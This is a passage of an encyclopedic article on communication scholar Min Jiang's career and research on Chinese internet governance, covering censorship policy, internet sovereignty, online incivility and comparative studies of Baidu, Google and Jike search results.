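# Min Jiang: career and research on the Chinese internet

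## Education, posts and professional roles

Min Jiang is a professor of communication studies at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte (UNC Charlotte). She studies how the government regulates the Chinese internet, how companies run it and what ordinary users do with it. Since 2019 she has also worked on digital policy in Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. One of her most widely circulated pieces is a 2010 essay on how China's government develops the internet while keeping it under state control. By the end of 2011, according to Jiang's *Vita* (2024), it was among the ten most downloaded articles in the *SAIS Review of International Affairs* since 1981, and W.W. Norton later reprinted it in a comparative politics textbook.

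In *Researcher studies social media in China* (2015), written for the university, Newsome quotes Jiang as saying that Western news coverage alternates between portraying China as "an Orwellian state of total surveillance" and as a country of lively protest on its way to democracy. Most of Jiang's studies deal with what falls between these two portrayals, such as the role of internet companies in dealings between the state and its citizens.

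### The field and the setting

Communication studies examines how people make, send and interpret messages, and draws on sociology, political science and literary theory. Internet governance, the area of the field closest to Jiang's work, concerns the rules, institutions and technical decisions that determine how the internet runs and how people use it. In a 2021 article listed on Jiang's *Research Interests* page at UNC Charlotte, Jiang and two co-authors reduced the subject to three questions: who should regulate the internet, which issues regulation should cover, and by what mechanisms.

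China's government controls the internet partly at the border and partly through companies. Filtering equipment, which outsiders call the Great Firewall, sits on the links between Chinese and foreign networks and keeps users from reaching many foreign sites, including Google's search engine, Facebook and YouTube. It can return a false address when someone looks up a banned site, block traffic to particular servers, or break off a connection that contains a forbidden term. Inside the country, the government leaves much of the daily policing to companies. A Chinese platform needs a licence and is legally responsible for what its users post, so it pays moderators and runs software to delete material the authorities prohibit. In 2011 the authorities also introduced a rule requiring users of microblogs, the Chinese counterparts of Twitter, to register under their real names. Companies have a good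 deal of influence over how strictly such rules are applied, which is why they feature so prominently in Jiang's research.

BRICS is a group of large countries outside the long-established rich industrial powers. It is named for the initials of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the five members that Jiang's comparative work covers. The group has since admitted other countries, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia.

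### Beijing and Purdue

Jiang earned a BA in 1999 and an MA in 2002 at Beijing Foreign Studies University. The department's profile at UNC Charlotte, *Min Jiang*, lists the BA as English and the MA as English and International Affairs. Newsome describes the BA more specifically as American studies and British literature, and the MA as Australian studies. The latter fits a grant Jiang held in 2001 from the Australia-China Council to compare how the *Beijing Youth Daily* and *The Sydney Morning Herald* portrayed Australia and China.

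Many of Jiang's friends went on to become diplomats. Jiang went into television news. In 2001 she worked for Beijing Television as an editor and broadcaster of English-language news, translating local stories from Chinese and recording them. She then spent 2001 and 2002 at China Central Television, the national state broadcaster, where she turned material from foreign agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press into international news in Chinese. The job involved deciding what a Chinese audience would see of the outside world, under rules that other people had set. Jiang told Newsome that it taught her "quite a bit about how to get around the rules", and added: "People don't censor everything." It is an insider's remark about one newsroom some years earlier, and too slight to count as evidence about Chinese censorship in general. But the idea that control is uneven, and that people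 inside the system have some room to move, recurs in the academic work. (Jiang's last job before graduate school was of another kind altogether, as assistant to the director Quentin Tarantino on the Beijing shoot of *Kill Bill*.)

Jiang moved to Purdue University in Indiana in 2002 and received a PhD in communication in 2007, with a concentration in media, technology and society. She studied Chinese e-government, meaning the websites and other online services through which officials inform the public and hear from it. Newsome mentions both a thesis and a dissertation on the topic. It is unclear which degree the thesis was for, since her master's was in Australian studies and the earliest e-government paper on her own list is a conference paper from November 2004, when she was already at Purdue.

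In the dissertation *Citizen interactions with Chinese government networks*, Jiang set out to show that the same government websites could both control citizens and give them ways to take part in politics. Jiang drew the theory from Anthony Giddens and Wanda Orlikowski. Giddens, a sociologist, had argued that social structures consist of rules and resources that both limit and enable what people do, and that people maintain or change those structures through their actions. Orlikowski, who studies technology in organisations, had applied the same reasoning to technology, arguing that people build and adapt it and that it then shapes what they do next. For Jiang, this meant looking at how officials had designed a government forum and how citizens used it, rather than treating it as simply an instrument of surveillance or simply a public square.

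One of Jiang's two studies was an inventory of the features on provincial government portals, recording what each site let a visitor learn or do. The blog 88 Bar, in *China's e-government*, described this graduate research as covering 30 provincial sites and four channels for consulting the public: questions to officials, online petitions, opinion polls and comment boxes. The sites did better at publishing information and collecting opinions than at encouraging discussion or feeding opinions into decisions. Jiang concluded that, despite the official language of transparency and democracy, "practice lags far behind slogans".

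The other study examined a discussion forum run by a provincial government. Jiang counted and classified the messages, then read them closely for their themes and treatment of power. The government tried to steer political discussion on the forum, while citizens used it to challenge officials and demand justice. Jiang concluded that such forums were "fertile grounds" for public deliberation in China, and that people would have to bring about any change, since technology could only help.

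The dissertation's two studies show that the channels existed and that some citizens used one of them to criticise authority. They provide much less evidence about results. Jiang left interviews with forum participants for future research, so the dissertation could not show what users thought they had gained, and neither study tracked whether officials acted on complaints. Newsome writes that Jiang found the internet gave people a sense of a more responsive government, which is plausible given the two studies, although neither measured it.

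### Posts at UNC Charlotte

Jiang joined UNC Charlotte as an assistant professor in 2007, became an associate professor in 2013 and has been a full professor since 2020. She has also belonged to the university's international studies faculty since 2008. In 2009 she published the Purdue research in an article on government portals, which she wrote with a master's student.

She had briefly considered returning to China but stayed because, Newsome reports, her writing on politics and open communication would face more restrictions there. In the same profile, Jiang accepted that her work was critical of China but did not think it unfair, and she credited the government with lifting 300 million people out of poverty in recent decades. She said this record had produced "authoritarian legitimacy", meaning public acceptance that a government earns through results rather than elections. The argument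 explains why many citizens might support the government, but it does not answer the complaint that those who don't are not free to say so, and Jiang did not offer it as an answer. She doubted that the internet alone would make China democratic, though she thought it could gradually make politics more open and officials more accountable. These views date from 2015, and her later writing on the Chinese state is a better guide to what became of that hope.

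Jiang has stayed abroad, but her work still reaches Chinese readers. A Chinese journal published a translated version of one of her search engine studies in 2017, and another published a version of the 2021 policy article in 2022. In July 2025 Jiang spoke at Peking University, whose journalism school then published a profile of her work. The Shanghai news site *The Paper* picked up the profile, according to UNC Charlotte's *Jiang & Li Present at the Chinese Internet Research Conference*. The talk was about concentration in media markets, a less sensitive subject than censorship, so the coverage is weak evidence of how Chinese editors would treat the rest of her writing.

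Jiang has yet to publish a long-planned book, *China vs. Information*, on the contest between state control and the small-scale power of users. She won a semester's research leave in 2014 to write it. Newsome described it as under way in 2015, and UNC Charlotte's *Current Projects* still includes it among her plans, with the dates 2024 to 2026. Her overall argument is therefore spread across articles, chapters and a co-edited volume. In her vita, Jiang marks many of the articles as either peer reviewed, meaning that outside specialists assessed them, or reviewed by the editors only. The search engine studies were peer reviewed, while the 2010 essay was invited and reviewed by the journal's editors.

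### Research networks, editing and teaching

From 2010 to 2018 Jiang was an affiliate researcher at the Center for Global Communication Studies, part of the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School. Newsome reports that a Penn colleague's work on how Chinese citizens used the internet prompted Jiang to look beyond government websites to the public and to the internet's wider effects. Newsome does not name the colleague, but Guobin Yang, a Penn sociologist who studies online activism in China, fits the description. In 2013 and 2014 Jiang belonged to a three-person team on Chinese media activism that Yang led. She and Yang wrote an article on political satire in 2015, and in a 2016 book chapter she extended an argument he had published earlier about the internet and civil society.

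Jiang's longest association is with the Chinese Internet Research Conference, an annual meeting that moves between host universities. Researchers started it at the University of Southern California when China had 22.5 million people online, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute's *10th Annual Chinese Internet Research Conference*. It has drawn journalists, lawyers and people from the industry as well as academics. Jiang first presented there in 2005, as a doctoral student. She helped organise the 2015 meeting at the University of Alberta and that year joined the secretariat, whose members advise each year's hosts, choose the best student papers and raise money.

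Jiang has also used the conference to try out research. Her paper on Jike, a state-backed search engine, was on the programme in 2012, two years before the article appeared. In 2013 she presented early versions of two studies, one on real-name registration and one on government microblogs, the second of which later won a prize. The 2015 meeting led to a special journal issue on online incivility, which she edited with the political scientist Ashley Esarey. The same specialists meet every year, so papers get informed criticism early, though largely from people already interested in the questions. The conference's topics have widened along with Jiang's interests. In 2023 more than 70 scholars met in Chiang Mai, Thailand, to discuss Chinese technology in the Global South, according to Digital Asia Hub's *CIRC 2023* (2023), and the 2025 theme was the Chinese internet in the era of AI.

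Jiang was an associate editor of the journal *Communication & the Public* from 2019 to 2021. She turned down an offer to become its co-editor, citing in her vita a lack of financial support from UNC Charlotte. She sits on the boards of four journals, including the *International Journal of Communication*. In 2018 she co-edited three special issues, on the Chinese internet industry, online incivility, and social media and big data.

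Jiang is vice chair of the International Communication Association's Communication Law and Policy Division from 2025 to 2027 and will then chair it until 2029, according to her UNC Charlotte page. The division gave her its top faculty paper award in 2022, the same year she presented a paper there on Chinese internet sovereignty. Her other current affiliations, with the CyberBRICS project in Rio de Janeiro and the think tank New America in Washington, are part of her later shift towards comparative digital policy.

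Jiang teaches courses on global media, communication theory and the history of media technology from the printing press to AI, according to her teaching pages, *Dr. Min Jiang*. Her methods course covers interviews, surveys and data scraping, which means using software to collect material from websites in bulk. In 2022 she led a revision of the department's mass media concentration, which became Media and Technology Studies. Kristen Okamoto, then a student, co-wrote the article on Jike with Jiang. Weishan Miao, a doctoral student from Tsinghua University in Beijing who spent part of 2014 at UNC Charlotte, became the lead author of the 2021 study of 358 Chinese internet laws and policies.

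### The Confucius Institute

Jiang also helped bring a Confucius Institute to UNC Charlotte. These centres for Chinese language and culture on foreign campuses are partly funded by the Chinese government. Jiang coordinated the project in 2016 and 2017, and by her own account led the campus effort. She then chaired the institute's faculty advisory council until 2020. Pfeiffer University, also in North Carolina, had run an institute since 2008 with Shanxi University, which was also UNC Charlotte's Chinese partner. That institute moved to Charlotte in 2016, according to Peterson (2022), in *Confucius Institutes in the US that Are Closing*, a list for the National Association of Scholars, an advocacy group critical of the institutes.

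UNC Charlotte set out the terms for its Confucius Institute in *New Confucius Institute to Expand Educational, Cultural Offerings*. The university would share the cost with Hanban, an agency under China's education ministry. Two directors, one from each university, would report to a board chaired by a UNC Charlotte dean. Classes and events began in early 2018 and included language teaching in local schools, tutoring on campus and training for teachers of Chinese.

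The institute lasted less than three years. In July 2020 the university announced in *Confucius Institute programs to transition as part of strategic planning effort* (UNC Charlotte, 2020) that the institute would end and its language and culture programmes would move to the Department of Languages and Culture Studies. It described the change as part of planning for the college's next five years. The institute closed on 31 December 2020 (UNC Charlotte, 2021). Many American universities were closing theirs at the time. The University of Maryland's president blamed a 2019 defence law that made universities choose between an institute and certain federal money, as Human Rights Watch reported in *US Universities Close Confucius Institutes* (2020). UNC Charlotte mentioned neither the law nor political pressure in its announcement, so any link to them is conjecture.

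It is fair to ask whether this role affected Jiang's independence, since she was advising a body that a Chinese ministry helped fund while publishing on the Chinese government's control of the internet. She provided faculty oversight, and the institute worked on language and culture. Her publications can't show whether she chose not to write about some subjects. But in 2018, while she chaired the council, she and Esarey published an editorial arguing that the Chinese state tacitly encourages hostility among internet users to divide and rule them.

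## How the Chinese state governs online speech

Jiang began developing her account of online speech in two 2010 papers, eight years before her editorial with Esarey. Both address how political argument could be lively on the Chinese internet despite heavy government censorship. Her later studies examined specific government tools, such as identity checks and official microblogs, and in 2021 she and two colleagues counted the government's rules on online speech.

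### Authoritarian deliberation

The first paper, "Authoritarian Deliberation on Chinese Internet", takes its central concept from the political theorists Baogang He and Mark Warren, who set it out at length a year later in *Authoritarian Deliberation* (2011). They separated democracy from deliberation, though the two usually go together in democratic theory. They defined democracy as people's power, through votes and rights, over the decisions that affect them, and deliberation as communication in which people influence one another by persuasion. A government can permit some deliberation without any democracy. The result is authoritarian deliberation, or public discussion of policy within limits set by an undemocratic government.

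In a well-known example from 2005, officials in Zeguo, a township in eastern China, asked a random sample of residents to discuss a list of possible building projects, then funded the ones the residents ranked highest. The residents had real influence, but officials had drawn up the list and could have ignored the ranking.

Jiang applied the concept to the internet. She also distinguished weak publics, which only form opinions, from strong publics, such as parliaments, which also make binding decisions. In a democracy the two are connected, because voters can remove politicians who disregard them. Chinese internet users cannot vote officials out, and at most can embarrass them or alert their superiors.

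She sorted the Chinese internet into four kinds of space by their relation to the state. Party and government bodies run the central propaganda spaces, such as the discussion forum of the *People's Daily*. Companies run the government-regulated commercial spaces, which attract a large public whose speech the companies must censor to operate. In emergent civic spaces, citizens and voluntary groups run their own sites, with few resources and little legal protection. International deliberative spaces are hosted on foreign servers, beyond the reach of Chinese deletion orders, but the Great Firewall keeps most Chinese users from accessing them.

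The 2003 case of Sun Zhigang shows that discussion in the commercial spaces could help change national policy without a vote. Sun, a young graphic designer, died after a beating in Guangzhou, where the police had detained him for lacking residence papers. A newspaper broke the story, readers argued about it on portals and forums, and within months the central government abolished that form of detention.

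It is still debatable whether talk under censorship counts as deliberation. Theorists who follow Jürgen Habermas require that anyone can raise any point and that people yield to better arguments, not to fear. Censorship violates both conditions. It also makes the evidence incomplete, since an observer sees only the arguments that survived deletion. Jiang's best reply is that she is naming a hybrid, which she expressly separates from democratic deliberation. That reply works as long as persuasion actually takes place, as it did in the Sun case. No persuasion takes place on a government site that collects comments and ignores them, and an observer can't identify such sites by sorting them according to their relation to the state.

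Later research supports the idea that the type of space matters, though it classifies spaces differently. For *Designing Authoritarian Deliberation*, the political scientist Daniela Stockmann and colleagues combined 112 interviews with a national survey and an online experiment. They found that Weibo, a public microblog service, encouraged political talk more than WeChat, which people use mainly with existing contacts. Both are commercial spaces in Jiang's scheme, so ownership cannot explain the difference. The effect of design was smaller for sensitive topics.

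The concept has lasted beyond the more permissive period in which Jiang adopted it. According to He and Warren (2017), the Communist Party under Xi Jinping, who came to power in 2012, cracked down on liberal democracy as a foreign idea but kept developing what it calls consultative democracy. They saw no sign that this was making the regime itself democratic.

### Authoritarian informationalism and internet sovereignty

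The second paper followed a dispute between Google and Beijing. In January 2010 Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine, and in March it began redirecting mainland users to Hong Kong. That June the government published a white paper, "The Internet in China", which introduced "internet sovereignty" into official language, according to China Media Project's *Internet Sovereignty* (2015).

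Jiang used the term "authoritarian informationalism" for China's model of developing the internet while keeping it under state control. Informationalism is the sociologist Manuel Castells's word for an economy organised around processing information. She described the model as a blend of capitalism, authoritarianism and Confucianism. Private companies and foreign investors supply money and new services, while the state licenses the companies and censors through them. The Confucian element is the idea that government is a moral guardian to whom citizens owe some deference. This is the least convincing of the three, because Russia and Iran have combined commercial networks with political control without any Confucian tradition. Capitalism and authoritarianism therefore seem to explain most of the model.

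The model rests on what Jiang later called authoritarian legitimacy, which a government can gain without first becoming democratic. An expanding internet brings jobs and services, and lets officials be seen responding to complaints. This helps explain why a government so wary of online organising would spend heavily on getting people online. Legitimacy is hard to measure where open opposition is dangerous, because some apparent support is only caution.

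Rebecca MacKinnon, a writer on internet policy, proposed a rival label, "networked authoritarianism", in *Liberation Technology* (2011). She too argued that authoritarian governments could adapt to the internet and even use it to strengthen their legitimacy. The two labels overlap a good deal, but Jiang's gives more weight to economic development, so it better explains why Chinese companies cooperate.

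Internet sovereignty is the Chinese government's claim that a state has authority over the internet within its territory. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, recalled in an interview excerpted by China Digital Times that American academics in the mid-1990s had used the phrase to mean that cyberspace should govern itself. Jiang read the Chinese version as a restrictive doctrine that favours the state over its internet users.

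Jiang returned to internet sovereignty after the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12), which met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise a United Nations telecommunications treaty. Of the 144 eligible countries, 89 signed, including China and Russia. The United States, the EU countries, Japan and India were among the 55 that refused. In *China's "Internet Sovereignty"* (2013), Jiang thought the treaty's practical effect was minimal because governments and network operators already did most of the regulating at home. China, for instance, had limited control of its backbone networks to a few national companies. She argued that the treaty mattered more for the respectability its 89 signatures could lend to domestic controls. She also expected the Chinese approach to appeal to much of the Global South for decades. The signatures are weak evidence of that appeal, because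 the treaty also covered matters such as mobile roaming, and a country could sign it without wanting Chinese-style censorship.

Jiang ended the essay by writing that internet sovereignty is "ultimately about securing the rights and freedoms of its netizens". This contradicts the rest of the essay if it describes Chinese policy, so it makes sense only as a proposal for what the term should mean.

In a 2022 conference paper, Jiang asked whether Chinese internet sovereignty amounts to a "Westphalia for cyberspace". The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 is the usual shorthand for a world in which each state rules its own territory and stays out of its neighbours' affairs. The comparison fits Beijing's claim to rule its domestic network, but it fits the rest of the policy less well because, as China Media Project points out, China also claims the right to control information crossing its borders, even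 where this infringes the rights of people abroad.

### Real names, official accounts and satire

The state asserts its authority over individual users through real-name registration, which requires people to give a national identity number, a mobile phone number or similar proof of identity before posting. The authorities first applied the rule to microblogs, then extended it to all internet providers. China had 564 million internet users at the time of Jiang's 2013 essay.

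In "Managing the Micro-self" (2015), Jiang analysed the policy using Michel Foucault's concept of governmentality, meaning rule by shaping how people govern themselves. Officials need not read every post, because users who know that their accounts can be traced to their real names may decide not to post a risky remark. Jiang examined a wide range of users' experiences from 2012 and 2013. In her annotated list of publications at UNC Charlotte, she writes that the study challenges both the idea of an all-powerful state and the popular image of users as either obedient or resistant. The study treats internet companies as central because they had to carry out the checks.

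The companies had reason to go slowly, because each extra step at registration drives away some users. Sina, Weibo's owner, told American investors in its April 2012 annual report that it had not managed to verify all its users. Users' descriptions of their experience are good evidence of how they understood the rule, but they are less useful for measuring how much speech it suppressed, because self-censorship leaves no deleted posts to count.

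Officials also opened their own microblog accounts. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, put the number of official Weibo accounts at more than 300,000, including those of courts, police forces and propaganda offices. Jesper Schlaeger and Jiang studied one prominent city government's account in a 2014 article that won the journal *China Information*'s best-article prize. They called the account a "beta institution", after software released while still being tested, because the city was trying out ways of dealing with the public and with the commercial platform that hosted the account. They also thought local governments were turning from service providers into "service predictors". Posts and complaints show officials what residents are unhappy about, which helps them fix problems early and watch people.

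Schlaeger and Jiang did not expect such accounts to drive political reform or, in the short term, to reorganise the bureaucracy. One case cannot show how typical the findings are, and a prominent account is likely to be better run than most. But the case is useful evidence against the assumption that a government that listens more must also be loosening control.

In a 2015 article, Guobin Yang and Jiang studied how Chinese internet users make and share political satire. Earlier research had mostly analysed the content of jokes and treated them as resistance. Yang and Jiang instead studied satire as a networked practice and identified five types. They distinguished explicitly political satire from "ritual satire", which is mainly social. The "grass mud horse" is an imaginary alpaca that became famous in 2009. Its Chinese name sounds like an obscenity, and users mocked censorship by turning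 it into songs, videos and toys. Someone who forwards one of the songs may be protesting, or may simply want to share a joke with friends. Researchers therefore can't measure opposition by a joke's popularity, and they usually can't tell a sender's motive from the forwarded joke alone.

### Uncivil society

By 2018 Jiang had turned to how users treated one another. *Uncivil Society in Digital China* (Jiang and Esarey, 2018) begins by defining civility as respect for other people's right to express themselves, including in pursuit of social justice. Most other definitions tie civility to the norms of democratic debate, which makes them awkward to apply in China.

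This definition separates civility from politeness. Under it, the artist Ai Weiwei's photographs of a raised middle finger in front of famous landmarks are rude but civil, because they don't prevent anyone from answering. Police harassed and assaulted Ai for investigating why badly built schools had collapsed in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. They acted in the name of social stability, but their conduct was profoundly uncivil under the same definition.

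Two quarrels from 2012 illustrate what Jiang and Esarey meant by an uncivil society. Fang Zhouzi, known for exposing academic fraud, accused the popular blogger Han Han of using ghostwriters. Their supporters traded insults for months, nobody produced hard evidence, and millions of followers lost respect for public intellectuals in general. That July, Wu Danhong, a pro-government law professor, and Zhou Yan, a television reporter, argued on Weibo about a planned metal refinery and agreed to fight in Beijing's Chaoyang Park. Videos showed well-known liberals, including Ai, slapping Wu. The footage won Wu sympathy and made the liberals look like bullies.

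They argue that the state tacitly encourages such hostility as a way to divide and rule. Since 2004 it has paid commentators, nicknamed the "50-cent party", to defend it online, and some of them attack its critics. Unpaid volunteers do the same, often more persuasively. They also infer the state's encouragement from what censors leave alone, because a state that can erase discussion of democracy could do much more about abuse if it wanted to.

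Other explanations are possible. Rongbin Han, a contributor to the same special section, found that online disputes and scandals damaged public intellectuals, while official attacks had little effect. In *Wenming Bu Wenming*, De Seta (2018) treated incivility as something users define and produce in their everyday lives, without the need for a state strategy. When a Japanese actress called for friendship between China and Japan during a territorial dispute, she received more than 200,000 comments, many of them obscene. The authorities allowed the abuse to continue. Jiang and Esarey thought the authorities found it useful, but acknowledged that deleting it might also have been risky. If the authorities held back because they feared the reaction to deletion, their policy was different from one of cultivating nationalist anger.

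Leaked instructions telling commentators to provoke quarrels, or telling censors to leave them up, would be better evidence. The leaked material that Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts analysed in 2017 suggests the opposite, since the commentators mostly praised the government and avoided arguments. A researcher could also compare deletion rates for abusive and polite posts on equally sensitive topics. If censors removed polite criticism but left up abuse of critics, that would show selective tolerance. It would show a wish to divide the public only if censors also left up quarrels that bring the government no direct benefit. In 2021, however, regulators ran a campaign against feuding celebrity fan clubs.

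Jiang and Esarey's strongest defence is the word "tacitly", since they describe a permissive attitude and say that control is "far from monolithic or omnipotent". The evidence supports selective tolerance well, but not a deliberate strategy. They also define China's uncivil society partly as helping to perpetuate state power, so their claim that it helps the state is partly true by definition.

### The agencies and their rules

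In 2019 Tianru Guan, a communication scholar, criticised research on Chinese political communication for "authoritarian determinism", the habit of explaining whatever happens in China by its type of regime. The criticism partly applies to Jiang, whose two concepts of 2010 both begin with the word "authoritarian". South Korea, a democracy, also required large websites to verify users' identities in 2007, though its constitutional court struck the rule down in 2012. Regime type evidently does not explain why a government wants users' real names, but it may explain who can stop the government from requiring them.

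*Historicizing Internet Regulation in China* (Miao, Jiang and Pang, 2021) is Jiang's most substantial study of how the state governs online speech, and it examines the separate agencies that make up the state. Weishan Miao, Jiang and Yunxia Pang searched 44 sources, including legal databases, regulators' websites and law journals, and found 358 national internet policy documents issued between 1994 and 2017. They excluded local rules. Two doctoral students coded each document for its date, issuing agency, legal rank and subject, and their coding agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was at least 0.92 for every category).

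The network analysis counted a link between two agencies each time they issued a policy together. It then measured how many links each agency had and how often that agency lay on the shortest path between two others, which shows whether it acts as a bridge between them.

Seventy-one agencies helped make the rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology took part in 98 policies and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, in 56. These two ministries were also the main links between agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, established in 2014 and answerable to Xi, issued 47 policies in only four years. Agencies issued 102 of the policies jointly and the other 256 alone. Miao and colleagues concluded that Xi had centralised the direction of policy while ministries kept competing over its content.

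In *The Digital Dilemma*, Stockmann and Luo (2025) went further and rejected the "command and control" picture of the Chinese internet. They proposed "popular corporatism", in which the government also depends on platforms and their users. Jiang had made a similar point about companies in the real-name study. In both accounts, regime type still matters but explains less.

The subjects of the rules changed over time, as the shares calculated by Miao and colleagues show:

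| Subject | 1994–99 (24 policies) | 2000–10 (154) | 2011–17 (180) | All (358) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information services | 8% | 51% | 36% | 41% |
| Internet economy | 4% | 23% | 44% | 32% |
| Security | 46% | 10% | 14% | 14% |
| Infrastructure | 42% | 16% | 7% | 13% |

The first row covers more than censorship, because Miao and colleagues widened an older category, "content regulation", to include rules on algorithms, data and privacy. They sometimes treat the figure as the share of policy devoted to censorship, which it overstates by an unknown amount. The number of information-services policies rose after 2010, from about seven a year to about nine, and their share fell only because economic policies increased faster in number. This growth is consistent with *The state regulation of the Internet and social media*, a study of 39 social media rules, which places social control at the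 centre of regulation from 2012 to 2017.

Miao and colleagues called the state's way of regulating "rule by directives". Nearly 90 per cent of the documents were departmental rules or lower-ranking notices and opinions, which agencies can issue without going through the legislature. Only four were laws. The most cited document, a State Council regulation of 2000, requires commercial websites to obtain licences and lets many agencies supervise content in their own fields. Agencies can issue directives quickly, and in 2016 alone they issued six policies on ride-hailing apps. But directives are also vague and sometimes contradictory, so a company may not know what it is allowed to publish.

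Miao and colleagues called their database the most comprehensive they knew of. Li, Xu and colleagues had already analysed a larger set of 1,931 policies in *Examining China's Internet Policies through a Bibliometric Approach* (2018), presumably with looser criteria for what counts as a policy. They found that the rules had somewhat neglected personal data protection. Miao and colleagues' database is smaller but has the advantage that people read and coded every document in it.

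Much censorship never appears in published policy, which is a more serious limitation for the study of speech. The party's Central Publicity Department took part in only seven of the 358 documents, yet it manages media content daily through its own network of offices. Counting formal rules makes one of the most important censors look marginal. The authors acknowledge both this limitation and the fact that policies show what agencies intend rather than what they enforce.

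The database ends in 2017, the year the Cybersecurity Law took effect. In 2021 China adopted two more major laws, on data security and personal information. National law now plays a larger role than it did in the years the study covers, although agencies still issue directives to fill in the details. Extending the count beyond 2017 would show whether "rule by directives" still describes the system. Jiang returned to the subject in "Chinese Internet Policies" (2025), a six-page essay of historical reflections and suggestions for new research.

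## What the search engine studies measured and found

Jiang's earlier studies of search engines recorded what a person in China could find, whereas the count of 358 policies covered written rules. A page can be online and unblocked and still reach almost nobody if search engines omit it or rank it very low. Users seldom notice, because the results don't show what is missing.

Google had run a censored search service in China since 2006. After it moved to Hong Kong in 2010, its results had to cross the Great Firewall, while Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, operated inside the firewall and filtered its own results. Baidu claimed more than 75 per cent of the market in February 2011, according to PRI (2011). CKGSB Knowledge, a Beijing business school's magazine, later put Baidu's share of searches at 86.8 per cent and Google's at less than 7.

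In a 2013 interview published in *Search Control in China* (Jiang and Dîngă, 2014), Jiang said she had noticed how differently search engines behaved in China, the United States and elsewhere. She wanted to examine the commercial and political side of a tool that many people regard as neutral.

### Baidu and Google in 2010

For *The business and politics of search engines* (2014), Jiang used as search terms 316 popular Chinese "internet events", episodes that attract mass attention online and are often scandals or protests. She took the first ten results for each term from each engine, using searches made inside mainland China in late 2010. This gave her 3,160 links per engine, or 6,320 in total. She compared the engines on accessibility, overlap, ranking and bias.

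Accessibility means whether a link opens for someone in mainland China. If a link failed there but opened in the United States, Jiang attributed the failure to the Great Firewall. The interview with Dîngă includes her breakdown:

| | Baidu | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Links tested | 3,160 | 3,160 |
| Dead links | 125 | 91 |
| Filtering by the search engine | 22 | 10 |
| Blocking by the Great Firewall | 24 | 299 |
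| All inaccessible links | 171 (5.4%) | 400 (12.7%) |

Google's own ten came from SafeSearch, its filter for explicit material. The firewall blocked 299 links, 180 of them by breaking off the connection.

*Censorship Chokepoints* (2025), a paper on the points at which governments can control the internet, treats all 171 of Baidu's inaccessible links as banned in China, although nearly three-quarters of them were dead. Without the dead links, Baidu had 46 inaccessible links and Google had 309, a much wider gap than between their totals.

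However, the accessibility figures are a better guide to how censorship looked to users than to how much of it there was. They don't show that Baidu's users faced less censorship, because the test covered only links that an engine displayed. The 3,160 links therefore left out any page Baidu had dropped from its results, whereas a Google user who met a broken connection at least learned that the page existed. Jiang called Baidu's filtering "much subtler" than the firewall's, and *Censorship Chokepoints* adds that users may object less to filtering they can't see.

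Overlap means the share of links that appear in both engines' top ten, so one shared link is an overlap of 10 per cent. Jiang found an overlap of 6.8 per cent across the whole sample, which means someone who switched engines would have seen almost entirely different links. The overlap works out to about 215 shared links, or roughly two for every three searches.

Jiang's conclusion was "different search engines, different results and different social realities". The low overlap in links does not establish different social realities, since two different links can lead to the same news report or to articles that agree. Jiang also found little similarity in the order in which the engines listed their results, but this adds little to the overlap finding because the engines had so few links in common to compare.

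Search bias is a systematic tilt in what a search engine shows, for example towards its owner's services. Jiang tested for it using online encyclopedias, because Baidu owns one, Baidu Baike. Baidu often linked to Baidu Baike and rarely to its competitors, Hudong Baike and Chinese Wikipedia. Both competitors were much more prominent in Google's results.

Politics might explain why Baidu avoided Wikipedia, a foreign site whose articles Chinese censors do not control. Commercial rivalry is a more likely explanation for the near absence of Hudong Baike from Baidu's results, since Hudong Baike is a Chinese company under the same censorship rules as Baidu. But bias need not come from self-interest, since Google favoured Chinese Wikipedia, which it did not own, even though Hudong Baike had more entries and users.

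### Concentration, bias and parochialism

Jiang's second comparison, published in the *Journal of Communication* in 2014, added Jike, a search engine run by the *People's Daily*. The study examined concentration, bias and parochialism in results from mainland China.

Concentration here means how far search results point to a small number of sites. According to her summary for UNC Charlotte, Jiang found that search engines in China, particularly Baidu, tended to send users to well-established sites. A high ranking can reinforce itself by bringing a site visitors and links that help keep it highly ranked. But established sites may also be more useful, so concentration alone doesn't prove that a ranking is unfair.

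Her doubts about Baidu's impartiality were more serious. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, cite Jiang for the finding that 32 per cent of Baidu's results led to Baidu's own properties, while 8 per cent of Google's results led to Google properties. They credit the figures to the Baidu and Google study, but the figures probably come from the three-engine comparison, because Zha and Chang give them alongside the finding on parochialism.

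An earlier finding that Google favoured Chinese Wikipedia no longer held in data from 2011 and 2012, when Google gave Baidu Baike and Hudong Baike almost equal prominence. A company can change its ranking at any time, and this finding was out of date within a year or two.

Search parochialism is a search engine's tendency to keep users on content from their own country. Jiang found that the engines rarely directed Chinese users to content from abroad. In the interview, she gave the example of the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010. Search results in China came from state-approved sources, which focused on the government's rescue of Chinese citizens and said little about the protests.

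Besides censorship, Jiang listed language, the use of a searcher's location, and advertisers' demand for local audiences as possible causes. Local results can be helpful, such as when someone is looking for a nearby hairdresser. She proposed letting users choose their own filters, including a more international one, though she saw little prospect of that in China.

A fair measure of parochialism would also need a baseline, because a Chinese search about a Chinese event should return mostly Chinese pages. Even an unbiased engine's results would reflect censorship, since it can only rank pages that exist. In a passage that PESA Agora quotes, the China scholar Florian Schneider similarly argues that mainland search engines "systematically reproduce the biases" of China's media.

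### Jike and ChinaSo

In a 2012 paper for Ifri, a French research institute, Jiang argued that the Chinese internet remained authoritarian despite 15 years of market liberalisation. One of her reasons was that the government had begun building its own internet companies. Three state media organisations started search engines after Google's departure. The *People's Daily* launched Goso in 2010 and renamed it Jike the following year. The news agency Xinhua set up Panguso with the state-owned operator China Mobile, and China Central Television started the third.

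Jiang and Kristen Okamoto studied Jike in a 2014 article whose title offers three readings of it: "National Identity, State Ideological Apparatus, or Panopticon?"

National identity refers to Jike's image as a friendly, high-tech and patriotic service. The *People's Daily* put Deng Yaping, an Olympic table tennis champion, in charge. Quartz's *How not to launch a search engine with Chinese characteristics* adds that she was an official of the Communist Youth League, which made the appointment look political.

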